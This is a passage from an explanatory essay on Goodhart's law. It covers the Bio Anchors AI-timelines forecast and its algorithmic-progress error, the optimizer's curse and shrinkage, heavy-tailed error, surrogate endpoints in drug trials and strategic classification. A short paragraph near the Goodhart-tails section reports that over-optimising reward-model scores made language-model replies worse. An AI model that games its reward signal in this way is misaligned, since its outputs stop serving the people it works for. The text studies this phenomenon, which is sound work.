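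The Bio Anchors report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), is a good test of these ideas because its critics argued for years about which inputs mattered. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation training such an AI would take with 2020 methods. She then estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce that requirement, how quickly computation would get cheaper, and how much developers would spend. In her model, transformative AI becomes possible when developers can afford the computation it needs.

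The requirement came from six "biological anchors". Some started from the computing power of a human brain, and one counted all the computation in animals' nervous systems throughout evolution. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90% of her confidence across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. The range spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For that reason, one reader doubted in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that the report should make anyone much less uncertain. *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander's first review, gives the headline result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

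By February 2026, when Alexander revisited Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, its median in the 2050s looked far too late. Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper. Using John Crox's comparison of the forecast with Epoch AI's data, Alexander traced most of the error to algorithmic progress.

Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold. She had assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, but they became about 200% more efficient, a threefold improvement. Physical computation also grew faster than expected, partly because companies trained their models for longer, a factor she had left out.

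A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. Alexander puts the distance to cross at about twelve orders of magnitude, and the time needed is

years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth in effective compute)

| Inputs | Yearly growth | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| As Cotra assumed | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Only physical computation corrected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13 |
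| Both corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 |

At Cotra's rate of growth, making the requirement ten times larger or smaller changes the answer by only 1.8 years. To cut the answer from 22 years to 12 by changing the requirement alone, one would have to divide the requirement by about 300,000.

The anchors nevertheless got most of the attention. The evolutionary one was easy to criticise, partly because it treated every animal except nematode worms as negligible. But the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out. Alexander reports that the dates barely change if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, a human brain that has to plan over hours or days.

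It was still reasonable to worry about the anchors in 2020. An input's importance depends on how uncertain it is as well as on how much a given change in it affects the output. The anchors were uncertain by 20 orders of magnitude, and each one moved the forecast by 1.8 years, so the total effect could be decades. A Sobol analysis of the 2020 model would also have identified the anchors as important. It would have given algorithmic progress an index of zero because the model used a single fixed value for it, as Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research noticed. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data.

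Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis might have exposed the problem if the model had used a range of values, but the range for algorithmic progress would have needed to reach 200% a year. If Cotra had let it vary only from 20% to 40%, the simplified answer would have moved by less than three years, and the input would have looked unimportant.

Cotra had little reason to choose one that wide. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered this rate because researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark, whereas nobody could yet train a transformative AI and measure the saving. Her argument about proxies was sensible, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Matching AlexNet was also an easy task by then,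 and later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard ones. Using the 68% unchanged would have reduced the simplified answer from 22 years to 18, so the adjustment accounts for a little under half of the error from this input. Cotra had warned readers that, of the model's four main components, this was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about".

### Was it all Moore's law?

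The blogger nostalgebraist came closest to finding the weak point in advance. He argued that the whole model reduced to one assumption, that Moore's law (the long-running fall in the cost of computation) would continue. With enough cheap computation, even a very wasteful method such as simulating evolution would eventually produce AI. Assuming no further improvement in hardware lowered the model's probability of transformative AI by 2100 from 78% to 34%.

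Defenders of the report replied that the two cases were about seven orders of magnitude apart, so each tenfold improvement in hardware added only about six percentage points, and made even less difference to the chance of transformative AI within ten or twenty years. Alexander adds that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date once we grant them.

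Both sides were partly right, because they were looking at different outputs. Hardware trends over eighty years matter a lot to the chance by 2100, but much less to a date in the 2030s. The meteor comparison seems too favourable to the model, since few people doubt that we'll avoid a meteor, while many doubted that Moore's law would last. Nostalgebraist still picked the wrong input, but he was right that an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses. He mentioned algorithmic progress in passing as another example, quoting Cotra's own warning about it.

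Another defence, made by Karnofsky in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, was that the report was meant to set limits on the date rather than predict it exactly. The late limit looks safe, but the early one did not hold up well, because the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Cotra's own forecast had moved faster than the model's. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she brought her median forward to about 2040.

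### One name for several rates of progress

The threefold rate that replaced Cotra's 30% is itself a summary figure. It matches the best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, which Anson Ho and others published in 2024 using data on language models up to 2023. With updated data, the 95% interval for that estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. Later estimates are mostly higher and depend heavily on the method.

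Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score, C. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

where F is the computation used in training, k is how much capability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To estimate k, the researchers needed families of models that shared a training recipe, and they had enough data on only three, all from Meta's Llama series. The average k was 0.168, which gives exp(1.77), or about 6-fold a year. The second Llama family alone would give 4-fold, and the most recent one 20-fold. The researchers were suspicious of the 20 but had no strong reason to leave it out.

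The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, measured a slightly different quantity in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper estimates how quickly the computation needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Each level has its own rate. The median of these rates is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of them is 60-fold.

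With few data points, this kind of method can produce absurd results. In a 2026 survey for Epoch AI, Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. If that rate of improvement continued for a year, the total would be 5¹²-fold, or about 244 million-fold. The more serious estimates in the survey still range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Ho's own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and he admits that his guess might change from day to day.

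A range this wide changes the simplified forecast a lot, even when physical computation grows at its actual rate of 3.6-fold a year.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly rate | Years to cross twelve orders |
|---|---|---|
| Study published in 2024 | 3-fold | 12 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | 9 |
| Epoch AI survey, best guess | 10-fold | 8 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 7 |
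| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 5 |

Using the rate in the last row, a forecast starting from 2020 would have put transformative AI in 2025. That rate may be a fair measure of how quickly developers caught up with existing models between 2023 and 2025, but it is the wrong input for this forecast. A developer can catch up cheaply by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which does not help anyone build the first model at a new level.

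Even estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three figures of about 3-fold or 4-fold a year, two for the cost of training a model and the third for the cost of running one. The post estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10-fold, or roughly 30% a year, excluding the switch to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a later correction to how developers balanced model size against data. This matches Cotra's number but doesn't vindicate her forecast, because her model needed the total fall in the computation required, including savings from better training data.

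The post also warns about counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems in connecting them reduce the share of their capacity in use from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. They might call this a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, but a forecaster who has already counted the new chips at 60% should not also multiply by 1.5.

The two parts of effective compute, physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, may not be independent. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained modern Transformers and an older kind of network, the LSTM, at a range of sizes. At 10¹⁵ operations, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation for the same result. At 3 × 10¹⁶ operations it needed 26 times less, and if the trend continued to 10²³ it would need more than 20,000 times less. A company that switched to Transformers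 once and then only bought more chips each year would therefore appear to keep making algorithmic progress.

If this is right, a forecaster who assumes slower growth in physical computation should usually assume slower algorithmic progress too, and a test that changes one input at a time will understate the effect. The evidence is only suggestive, because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations and the 20,000-fold figure comes from extrapolating them about a millionfold. Ho also points out in the Epoch AI survey that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. Better data would explain that more easily.

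## Why the option with the best estimate usually disappoints

A forecast with a sound structure and careful inputs can still mislead anyone who uses it to pick the best of many options. This happens even if its estimates are too low as often as too high, and even if nobody cheats or changes anything. As with the bank's top-scoring borrowers, the option with the best estimate has usually been overestimated, so whoever picks it usually gets less than the estimate. This is the regressional mechanism in Garrabrant's taxonomy, and the easiest of the four to quantify.

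### How much of a high estimate is real

Call the real value of an option V, the error X and the estimate U, so that

U = V + X

Suppose that V and X are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Suppose also that both average zero, which for V only means measuring each option against the average option. Among all the options with a given estimate, the average real value is then

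E(V | U) = s × U, where s = var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

To see why, split V into sU and a remainder, R = V − sU. The covariance of R and U is var(V) − s × (var(V) + var(X)), which is zero for this value of s. Since R and U are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so R averages zero whatever U is. Statisticians call s the shrinkage factor. It is the share of the variance in the estimates that comes from real differences.

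With 100 options and both variances equal to 1, the estimates have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best estimate averages about 3.55. The shrinkage factor is a half, so the real value of that option averages only about 1.77. This is still far better than choosing at random, which averages zero, but someone who could see the real values would average 2.51. With 10,000 options, the best estimate averages 5.45 and the option's real value 2.72, so both the gain and the disappointment are larger.

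These estimates are unbiased in the usual sense, because the errors average zero among options with the same real value. But a person choosing sees only the estimates, and the errors do not average zero among options with high estimates.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this disappointment its name. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the option that looks best falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

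The curse weakens as the real values move apart, because errors then rarely determine which option has the best estimate. The expected disappointment is 0.54 when the gaps between neighbouring options are 1, and 0.07 when they are 3. The original paper gave 0.22 for gaps of 1 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

Their proof, which *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) goes through step by step, doesn't need bell curves. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is really best. Then

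Vₖ − Uₖ ≤ Vₖ − Uₘ ≤ Vₘ − Uₘ

The left-hand inequality holds because k has the highest estimate, and the right-hand one because m has the highest real value. The last expression is the negative of the error in m's estimate, and it averages zero because m is the best option whatever the estimates are. The first expression is the chooser's surprise on learning the real value of k. This surprise therefore averages zero or less, and the chooser is disappointed on average if the estimates ever put the wrong option on top.

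Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the estimates, the analyst writes down a prior, which is a probability distribution for the real values. She then combines it with each estimate by Bayes' rule and ranks the options by the results. With normal distributions, this means pulling each estimate towards the average of the prior:

corrected estimate = prior average + s × (estimate − prior average)

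If the prior is right, the corrected estimate of the winner is right on average, however many options we compare. The formula gives the average real value of all options with the same original estimate, and once we know an option's estimate, we learn nothing more about its real value from the fact that it ranked first.

The correction lowers expectations, but it changes the ranking only when some estimates are less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects whose real effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives. The estimation error had a standard deviation of 50 lives for 15 "grounded" projects and 200 for the other 15, which were "speculative". This gives shrinkage factors of 0.8 and 0.2.

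By the formula above, the best-looking grounded project has an average estimate of 194 lives saved but actually saves 155. The best-looking speculative project has an average estimate of 388 but saves 78. A speculative project had the highest estimate in 93% of the simulated runs, and a donor who chose the project with the highest estimate usually chose wrongly. The speculative projects were no worse than the others on average, but their estimates were a poorer guide to which of them were good.

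### Charities, beer and the choice of a prior

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar argument in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors who multiply several rough guesses to estimate how much good each charity does per dollar, then give to the one with the highest estimate. This method gives them no reason to prefer a well-supported estimate to a wild one.

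His example of a better method was BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers. It effectively gives every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore gets (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets 4.70. With n reviews, the shrinkage factor is n / (n + 10).

Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to extravagant promises. Suppose the values of our actions are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and somebody claims that a particular action is worth N, with a standard error of N. The shrinkage factor is 1 / (1 + N²), so the corrected value is N / (1 + N²). This reduces a claim of 1 to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust their estimates,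 but denied that a normal prior suits cases like this. His objection is reasonable, because a normal prior treats a value of 100 as practically impossible from the start. A prior with a thick enough tail would shrink large claims less.

Karnofsky admitted that priors are debatable. A deworming charity could be compared with other deworming charities, health charities or charities in general, and nobody knows the average for any of these groups. Even BeerAdvocate gave no reason for choosing ten extra reviews rather than one or a hundred, and Karnofsky recalled that its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number.

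Another commenter, David Barry, tried to show how much depends on this choice. He assumed that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for a round figure of $100, and that this is good enough to be in the top 5%. A typical charity of this kind would then spend about $4,500 per life saved if the middle 95% differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but only about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10.

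Those costs are for the typical charity. The corrected cost for the $100 charity also depends on the error in its estimate. A wider spread puts the prior average further from the estimate, but it also gives the estimate more weight. If the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 3, Barry's two priors both give a corrected cost of about $210. If it is typically wrong by a factor of 10, they give about $670 and $240. So a bad guess about the prior does the most harm when the estimates are rough, which is also when they need the most correction.

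In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), a former GiveWell analyst doubts that the correction is usable. The analyst grants that it may work very well for an organisation with a long record of estimates and measured results. Donors rarely have such a record, and the analyst argues that those who fill the gap with intuition shouldn't call their method Bayesian. The essay recommends looking at each option through several different models and funding projects whose results can be observed. This is good advice, but a donor who leaves the estimates uncorrected is also guessing, because she is setting s to 1, as if the estimates had no error or the real values had unlimited spread.

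GiveWell corrects the inputs to its models rather than the final figures. Its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) gives the example of a trial in which treating children for intestinal worms raised their adult income by 10%. GiveWell multiplies that effect by 0.13, because nobody has replicated the result and the effects on schooling were too small to explain it. It multiplies the measured benefit of vitamin A by 0.74, and takes the evidence on seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value. It rejected a proposal to rank programmes by a pessimistic figure, the 20th percentile of each estimate, because it thought this would correct for the same doubts twice.

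titotal suspects that GiveWell still favours uncertain programmes, because it examines each one separately and makes no allowance for having picked the winners. That would be a problem only if the adjustments are too small, since fully corrected estimates need no further allowance for selection. GiveWell doesn't know whether they are the right size, because it cannot observe the true effect of deworming on income. It has found at least one lapse. Differences between countries in the estimated value of bed nets came largely from data on insecticide resistance, which it now thinks are mostly noise.

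### When harder selection stops helping

With normal distributions, choosing more strictly always gives a better option on average, even though the disappointment grows. This result depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. A tail is light if it falls at least as fast as an exponential curve, and heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential. The normal distribution has a light tail, which falls faster than an exponential.

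*When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains the difference by how an extremely high estimate most likely arises. Under a bell curve, fewer than 1% of the values that are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. Extreme values become rare so quickly that a very high estimate usually combines a fairly high real value with a fairly large error. If the chance of an error above x is instead 1/x², doubling x only cuts that chance to a quarter, however large x is. A very high estimate then most likely comes from an ordinary option with an enormous error.

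*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a paper that grew out of the post, proves both halves of this for errors independent of V. If the tail of the error falls faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, stricter selection raises the average of V without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, stricter selection eventually returns the average of V to its value without selection. As a reader of the post objected, "catastrophic" is a strong word for this, because the selected options are on average no worse than options picked at random.

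Suppose that V and X in the earlier example again have variances of 1, but that one estimate in 10,000 also contains a slip, such as a misplaced decimal point, that adds between 100 and 10,000. The average real value is 1.87 for the top 1% of estimates and 2.16 for the top 0.1%. But it is about zero for the top 0.01%, because almost all of those estimates contain slips.

If the real values have a heavier tail than the estimation errors, the highest estimates mostly reflect high real values. A commenter on GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* argued that the curse is then not a serious problem for someone who only wants the right ranking. This may be true of some health programmes. Ord noted that a few save nearly as much money as they cost, or more, so their cost-effectiveness has no clear upper limit.

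### When error depends on the real value

If the error isn't fully independent of the real value, the result can fail even when the tails are light. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the real value V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options with V between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. If every option had the large error, stricter selection would raise the average V without limit. Making the estimates of the best options perfect removes this benefit. An estimate above 6 then almost certainly belongs to a mediocre option, because a real value above 6 is much rarer than an error large enough to lift a mediocre option that high. Kwa and colleagues say the average V approaches zero as selection gets stricter. It actually approaches 1, because the mediocre options with V closest to 1 need the smallest errors to reach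 a high estimate, but either way it stops growing.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possibilities by what happens as the chooser raises the cut-off, the lowest estimate she will accept:

| Case | Average real value of the accepted options | Link between estimate and real value among them |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Rises to its maximum | Remains |
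| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Fades to nothing |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | May fade |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | No longer useful |

Normal distributions give the benign case. The accepted estimates lie so close together that error accounts for nearly all the differences in real value among them, although as a group they keep improving. Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow the real value and the error to have a covariance, c. With a for the variance of the real value and b for the variance of the error, the shrinkage factor becomes

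s = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They assume that a is larger than b, which keeps s positive. Otherwise s can be negative (for example, if a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5), and then higher estimates go with lower real values. But people would be unlikely to adopt such a proxy, because it would be negatively correlated with the real value in ordinary data too.

Independent heavy-tailed error leads to the weak case, as in the theorem from Kwa and colleagues. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's analysis, the strong case requires error that is heavy-tailed and also largest for the worst options. Something like this might happen with investment funds if managers with little skill made the wildest bets. The highest returns in any year would then come mostly from lucky managers with little skill.

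In one version of their example, the real value g follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Every error is at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds x is exp(−g(x² − 1)). For an option with a real value of 1, an error above 3 has a chance of about 0.03%. For an option with a real value of 0.01, the chance is 92%. Working out the averages gives:

| Cut-off | Share of options above it | Their average real value |
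|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 13% | 1.8 |
| 7 | 2.3% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.0025 |

Moderate selection helps, because excellent options still make up a good part of those above the cut-off. At higher cut-offs, excellent options become much rarer than bad options with huge errors, and the average real value of the options above a high cut-off m is close to 1/m². Oddly, this average falls faster as m rises if the error has a somewhat lighter tail, because only an even worse option can then produce an error of the same size.

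### What the chooser has to know about the error

To correct an estimate, a chooser needs to know how much the real values vary and how much the errors vary, including whether some options' estimates are more reliable than others. The chooser also needs to know whether the options share errors. A mistake that raises every estimate by the same amount cannot affect the choice, so a chooser who treats shared errors as independent will correct too much.

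Repeated measurement can supply some of this. If two estimates of each option have independent errors of equal variance, the correlation between them equals the shrinkage factor. In Ord's example, a person scores 150 on an IQ test where the average is 100. If scores on two such tests have a correlation of 0.9, we should expect the person to score about 145 on the next one. An analyst who has many estimates of the same kind and knows their error variance can also subtract it from the variance of the estimates to get the variance of the real values.

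Someone with two independent estimates of each option can avoid using a prior by choosing with one estimate and predicting from the other. The second estimate is unbiased because it played no part in the choice, but the choice is worse because it uses only part of the evidence. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) developed confidence intervals that account for the selection directly. None of these methods detects an error that repeats across estimates. If two teams rely on the same flawed study, their estimates will agree, and the shared error will look like real value.

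Tails are harder to learn about because they concern rare events. In the example with slips, an auditor who checked 1,000 estimates would have a 90% chance of finding no slip. Dependence is even harder to detect, because doing so requires knowing the real values of options with extreme estimates. Kwa and colleagues studied reward models, which score the replies of AI language models during training. The scores of 16,000 replies were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed error. But earlier experiments had found that pushing such scores too high made the replies worse. Independent light-tailed error would not cause this, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on the quality of the reply.

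Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that without a mathematical description of the error, nobody can know in advance where optimisation starts to do harm. If the real value can be measured at some expense, a chooser can still look for that point by raising the cut-off in steps and checking a sample each time. In the strong case above, she would see the average real value rise to 1.8 at a cut-off of 4 and fall back below 1 by a cut-off of 7.

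## Why changing a predictor may not change the outcome

Changing a proxy may not improve the outcome at all, even if the forecast model has an excellent record. Garrabrant classifies this as the causal mechanism, and it can occur without noise, extreme values or dishonesty. Using a proxy to select among existing options is different because it usually yields a better option than the average one, even if that option falls short of its estimate.

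Suppose that half the homes in a country have keen parents, who care a lot about reading. Of these homes, 80% have many books, compared with 20% of the others. Children read well in 70% of the keen homes and 30% of the others, and the books themselves make no difference. A researcher who records only books and reading will find that

P(reads well | many books) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

P(reads well | few books) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

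The first 0.8 is the share of homes with many books where the parents are keen. This forecast is accurate, so a teacher who wants to guess which new pupils read well should ask about books at home.

Now the government gives books to every home that lacks them. The forecast rises to 62% for every child, but the true rate is

P(reads well | do(many books)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50

which is what it was before. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks a value that someone has set by action. If z stands for the common causes of X and Y (here, how keen the parents are), the two probabilities are

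P(Y | X = x) = Σ P(Y | x, z) × P(z | x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | x, z) × P(z)

The prediction from seeing books in a home and the prediction from putting them there differ only in the weights they give to keen and less keen parents. A home that already has books is more likely to have keen parents, but giving a home books doesn't change how likely its parents are to be keen. The teacher also can no longer use books to make the forecast, because after the programme every home has them.

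Most real predictors probably have some effect of their own. If books raised a child's chance of reading well by 5 percentage points in either sort of home, the forecast would be 67% with many books and 38% with few. The national rate would start at 52.5%. Based on the forecast, we would expect the programme to raise it to 67%, but it would actually rise to only 55%.

A researcher who had also recorded how keen the parents were could have seen the problem in advance. Among keen homes alone, children read equally well with and without books. Without that record, a larger sample would not help, because the same 62% and 38% would appear in a country where the books caused the whole difference. A lottery for free books would show whether they improve reading. Half the winners and half the losers would have keen parents, so any difference in reading would come from the books.

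A predictor can also be a result of the outcome, as fever is a result of infection. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal cases include acting on a link between the real quantity and its measure. A pill that brings down a fever does not treat the infection, and it makes the thermometer a worse guide to who is infected. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, suggests that the protein plaques in the brains of Alzheimer's patients may likewise be only a symptom. But in a 2022 trial, the drug lecanemab, which clears the plaques, slowed patients' decline by about 27% over 18 months. So the plaques probably cause some of the damage, though clearing them did not stop the disease.

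### Drugs that improved the numbers

In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors were more likely to die if they had frequent extra heartbeats. Drugs could suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they also saved lives. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), it recruited patients who had at least six extra beats an hour and had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to a drug or a placebo only after checking that the drug suppressed that patient's extra beats, so the proxy could improve in everyone who took a drug.

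The researchers stopped using two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. After an average of 10 months, 8.3% of the patients on these drugs had died, compared with 3.5% of those on placebo, according to NEJM Clinician's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991).

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
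| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

A second trial continued with the third drug, moricizine. According to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, this trial also ended early, because too many patients died in their first two weeks on the drug and a long-term benefit looked unlikely.

If the extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them should have made no difference to deaths. Deaths rose, so the drugs also did harm in some other way, which the researchers could not identify. A randomised trial measures a drug's total effect, so CAST cannot show whether suppressing the beats was useless or helped a little but was outweighed by the harm.

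The second example is the cholesterol drug torcetrapib. Heart attacks are less common in people with more HDL ("good") cholesterol and more common in people with more LDL ("bad") cholesterol. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 high-risk patients took a statin, a standard drug for lowering LDL, and a randomly chosen half also took torcetrapib. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72% and lowered LDL by 25%. It had also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points, but a typical heart-risk score would still have improved.

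The researchers planned to follow patients for 4.5 years on average, but NEJM Clinician reports that the trial ended after a median of 550 days because of deaths in the torcetrapib group. The rate of major heart problems and strokes was 25% higher in that group, and the death rate was 58% higher (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%).

Higher blood pressure was an obvious possible cause of the deaths. But the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose pressure rose more were less likely to die than those whose pressure rose less. This doesn't rule out blood pressure as a cause, because the size of the rise wasn't assigned at random, and patients with larger rises may have been healthier to begin with. The investigators also suspected aldosterone, a hormone that torcetrapib increased, but reached no firm conclusion.

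If a side effect caused torcetrapib's harm, raising HDL might still be good for people, but later evidence makes this less likely. *Safety of anacetrapib in patients with or at high risk* (2010) found that anacetrapib, a drug of the same class, changed both kinds of cholesterol and probably did not share torcetrapib's harm. In 2017 a trial in about 30,000 patients reported that anacetrapib doubled HDL but reduced major coronary events by only 9%, roughly what would be expected from the fall in other cholesterol. Genes provide another test because children inherit variants largely by chance. Benjamin Voight and colleagues reported in 2012 that carriers of a variant that raises HDL had about as many heart attacks as everyone else, when they should have had 13% fewer if HDL were protective.

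### When a measurement can stand in for the outcome

Doctors call a measurement that replaces the real outcome in a trial a surrogate endpoint. Surrogates are tempting because a drug's effect on cholesterol shows within weeks, while its effect on deaths may take years and thousands of patients. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. With Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the real outcome, his criteria are:

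- Z affects S.
- Z affects Y.
- S predicts Y.
- Among patients with the same S, Z makes no further difference to Y: P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the surrogate must account for the whole effect of the treatment. Cholesterol did not meet it for torcetrapib. If cholesterol had accounted for the drug's whole effect, patients taking it should have had fewer heart attacks, but they did not.

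Checking the condition requires a trial that measures Y, so a surrogate can save time only on later treatments. The check is also partly observational, because patients on a drug and patients on a placebo who end up with the same cholesterol probably started with different levels and may differ in other ways too.

Even a surrogate that causes the outcome can mislead if we look only at averages. Suppose a drug lowers a harmful substance by one unit in 80 of every 100 patients and raises it by one unit in the other 20. If each of the 80 becomes 1 percentage point less likely to die and each of the 20 becomes 10 points more likely, the average level falls by 0.6 units, but 1.2 more patients per 100 are expected to die. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and it can happen even though less of the substance is better for every patient.

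LDL cholesterol has one of the best records of any surrogate. Neeli and Rader, in *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein (CETP) Inhibitors*, credit statins, which lower LDL, with revolutionising the treatment of heart disease. In 2010 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration combined data from 26 statin trials involving about 170,000 patients. For each reduction of 1 millimole per litre in LDL, heart attacks, strokes and operations to open arteries fell by about a fifth, and deaths from all causes by about a tenth. Ezetimibe, a drug that works differently, later reduced heart attacks and strokes by about as much as its effect on LDL predicted.

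Yet torcetrapib lowered LDL too. The statin trials are good evidence that lowering LDL helps, but they cannot rule out that a new LDL-lowering drug will do some unrelated harm. There is therefore more reason to trust LDL as a proxy for another statin than for the first drug of a new class.

### Scores that people try to raise

People who face a credit score or a hiring test choose for themselves what to change, unlike patients in a trial, who take what the doctor gives them. Computer scientists call the study of such choices strategic classification. In the usual model, a person with features x chooses the change a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a), where f is the score and c(a) is what the person gives up to make the change.

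Early work in this field treated all such changes as cheating. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the difference by the effect on the real outcome Y:

improvement = average Y after people respond to the score − average Y before

A score encourages improvement if the changes people make in response to it improve the real outcome. Otherwise it encourages gaming, even if nobody means to deceive anyone. Suppose a software company favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. They become better programmers if contributing builds skill, but not if good programmers simply like to contribute. The company's old records could look identical in both cases.

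Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who can reliably design scores that encourage improvement must also be able to work out what causes what. Their argument considers a method that finds such a score whenever one exists, given any data and the effort needed to change each variable. It takes two linked variables and assumes that people can change the first without effort, but can directly change anything else only with prohibitive effort. If the first causes the second, some score will get people to raise the second, and the method will find it. If the second causes the first, no score can do so, and the method will report failure. Running the method once for each linked pair therefore reveals the direction of every cause. Ordinary records can't reveal these directions in general, so no method that relies on them alone can always succeed. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always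 improve its effect. Good incentives are still possible because experiments can supply the missing causal knowledge.

It may seem enough to remove every input that is not a cause. But people's costs matter too, as a simple version of another of their examples shows. Suppose study increases skill, skill shows up in a portfolio of past work, and an employer scores only the portfolio. An applicant chooses extra study s and portfolio improvement p, and maximises p minus the cost

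½s² − ½sp + ⅝p²

Because the middle term has a minus sign, study makes the portfolio easier to improve. The best choice is then p = 1 and s = ½, so the applicant studies more even though the employer never looks at study. If the sign is plus instead, study and portfolio work compete for time, and the best choice is p = 1 and s = −½. The portfolio improves by the same amount, but the applicant studies less than before and becomes less skilled.

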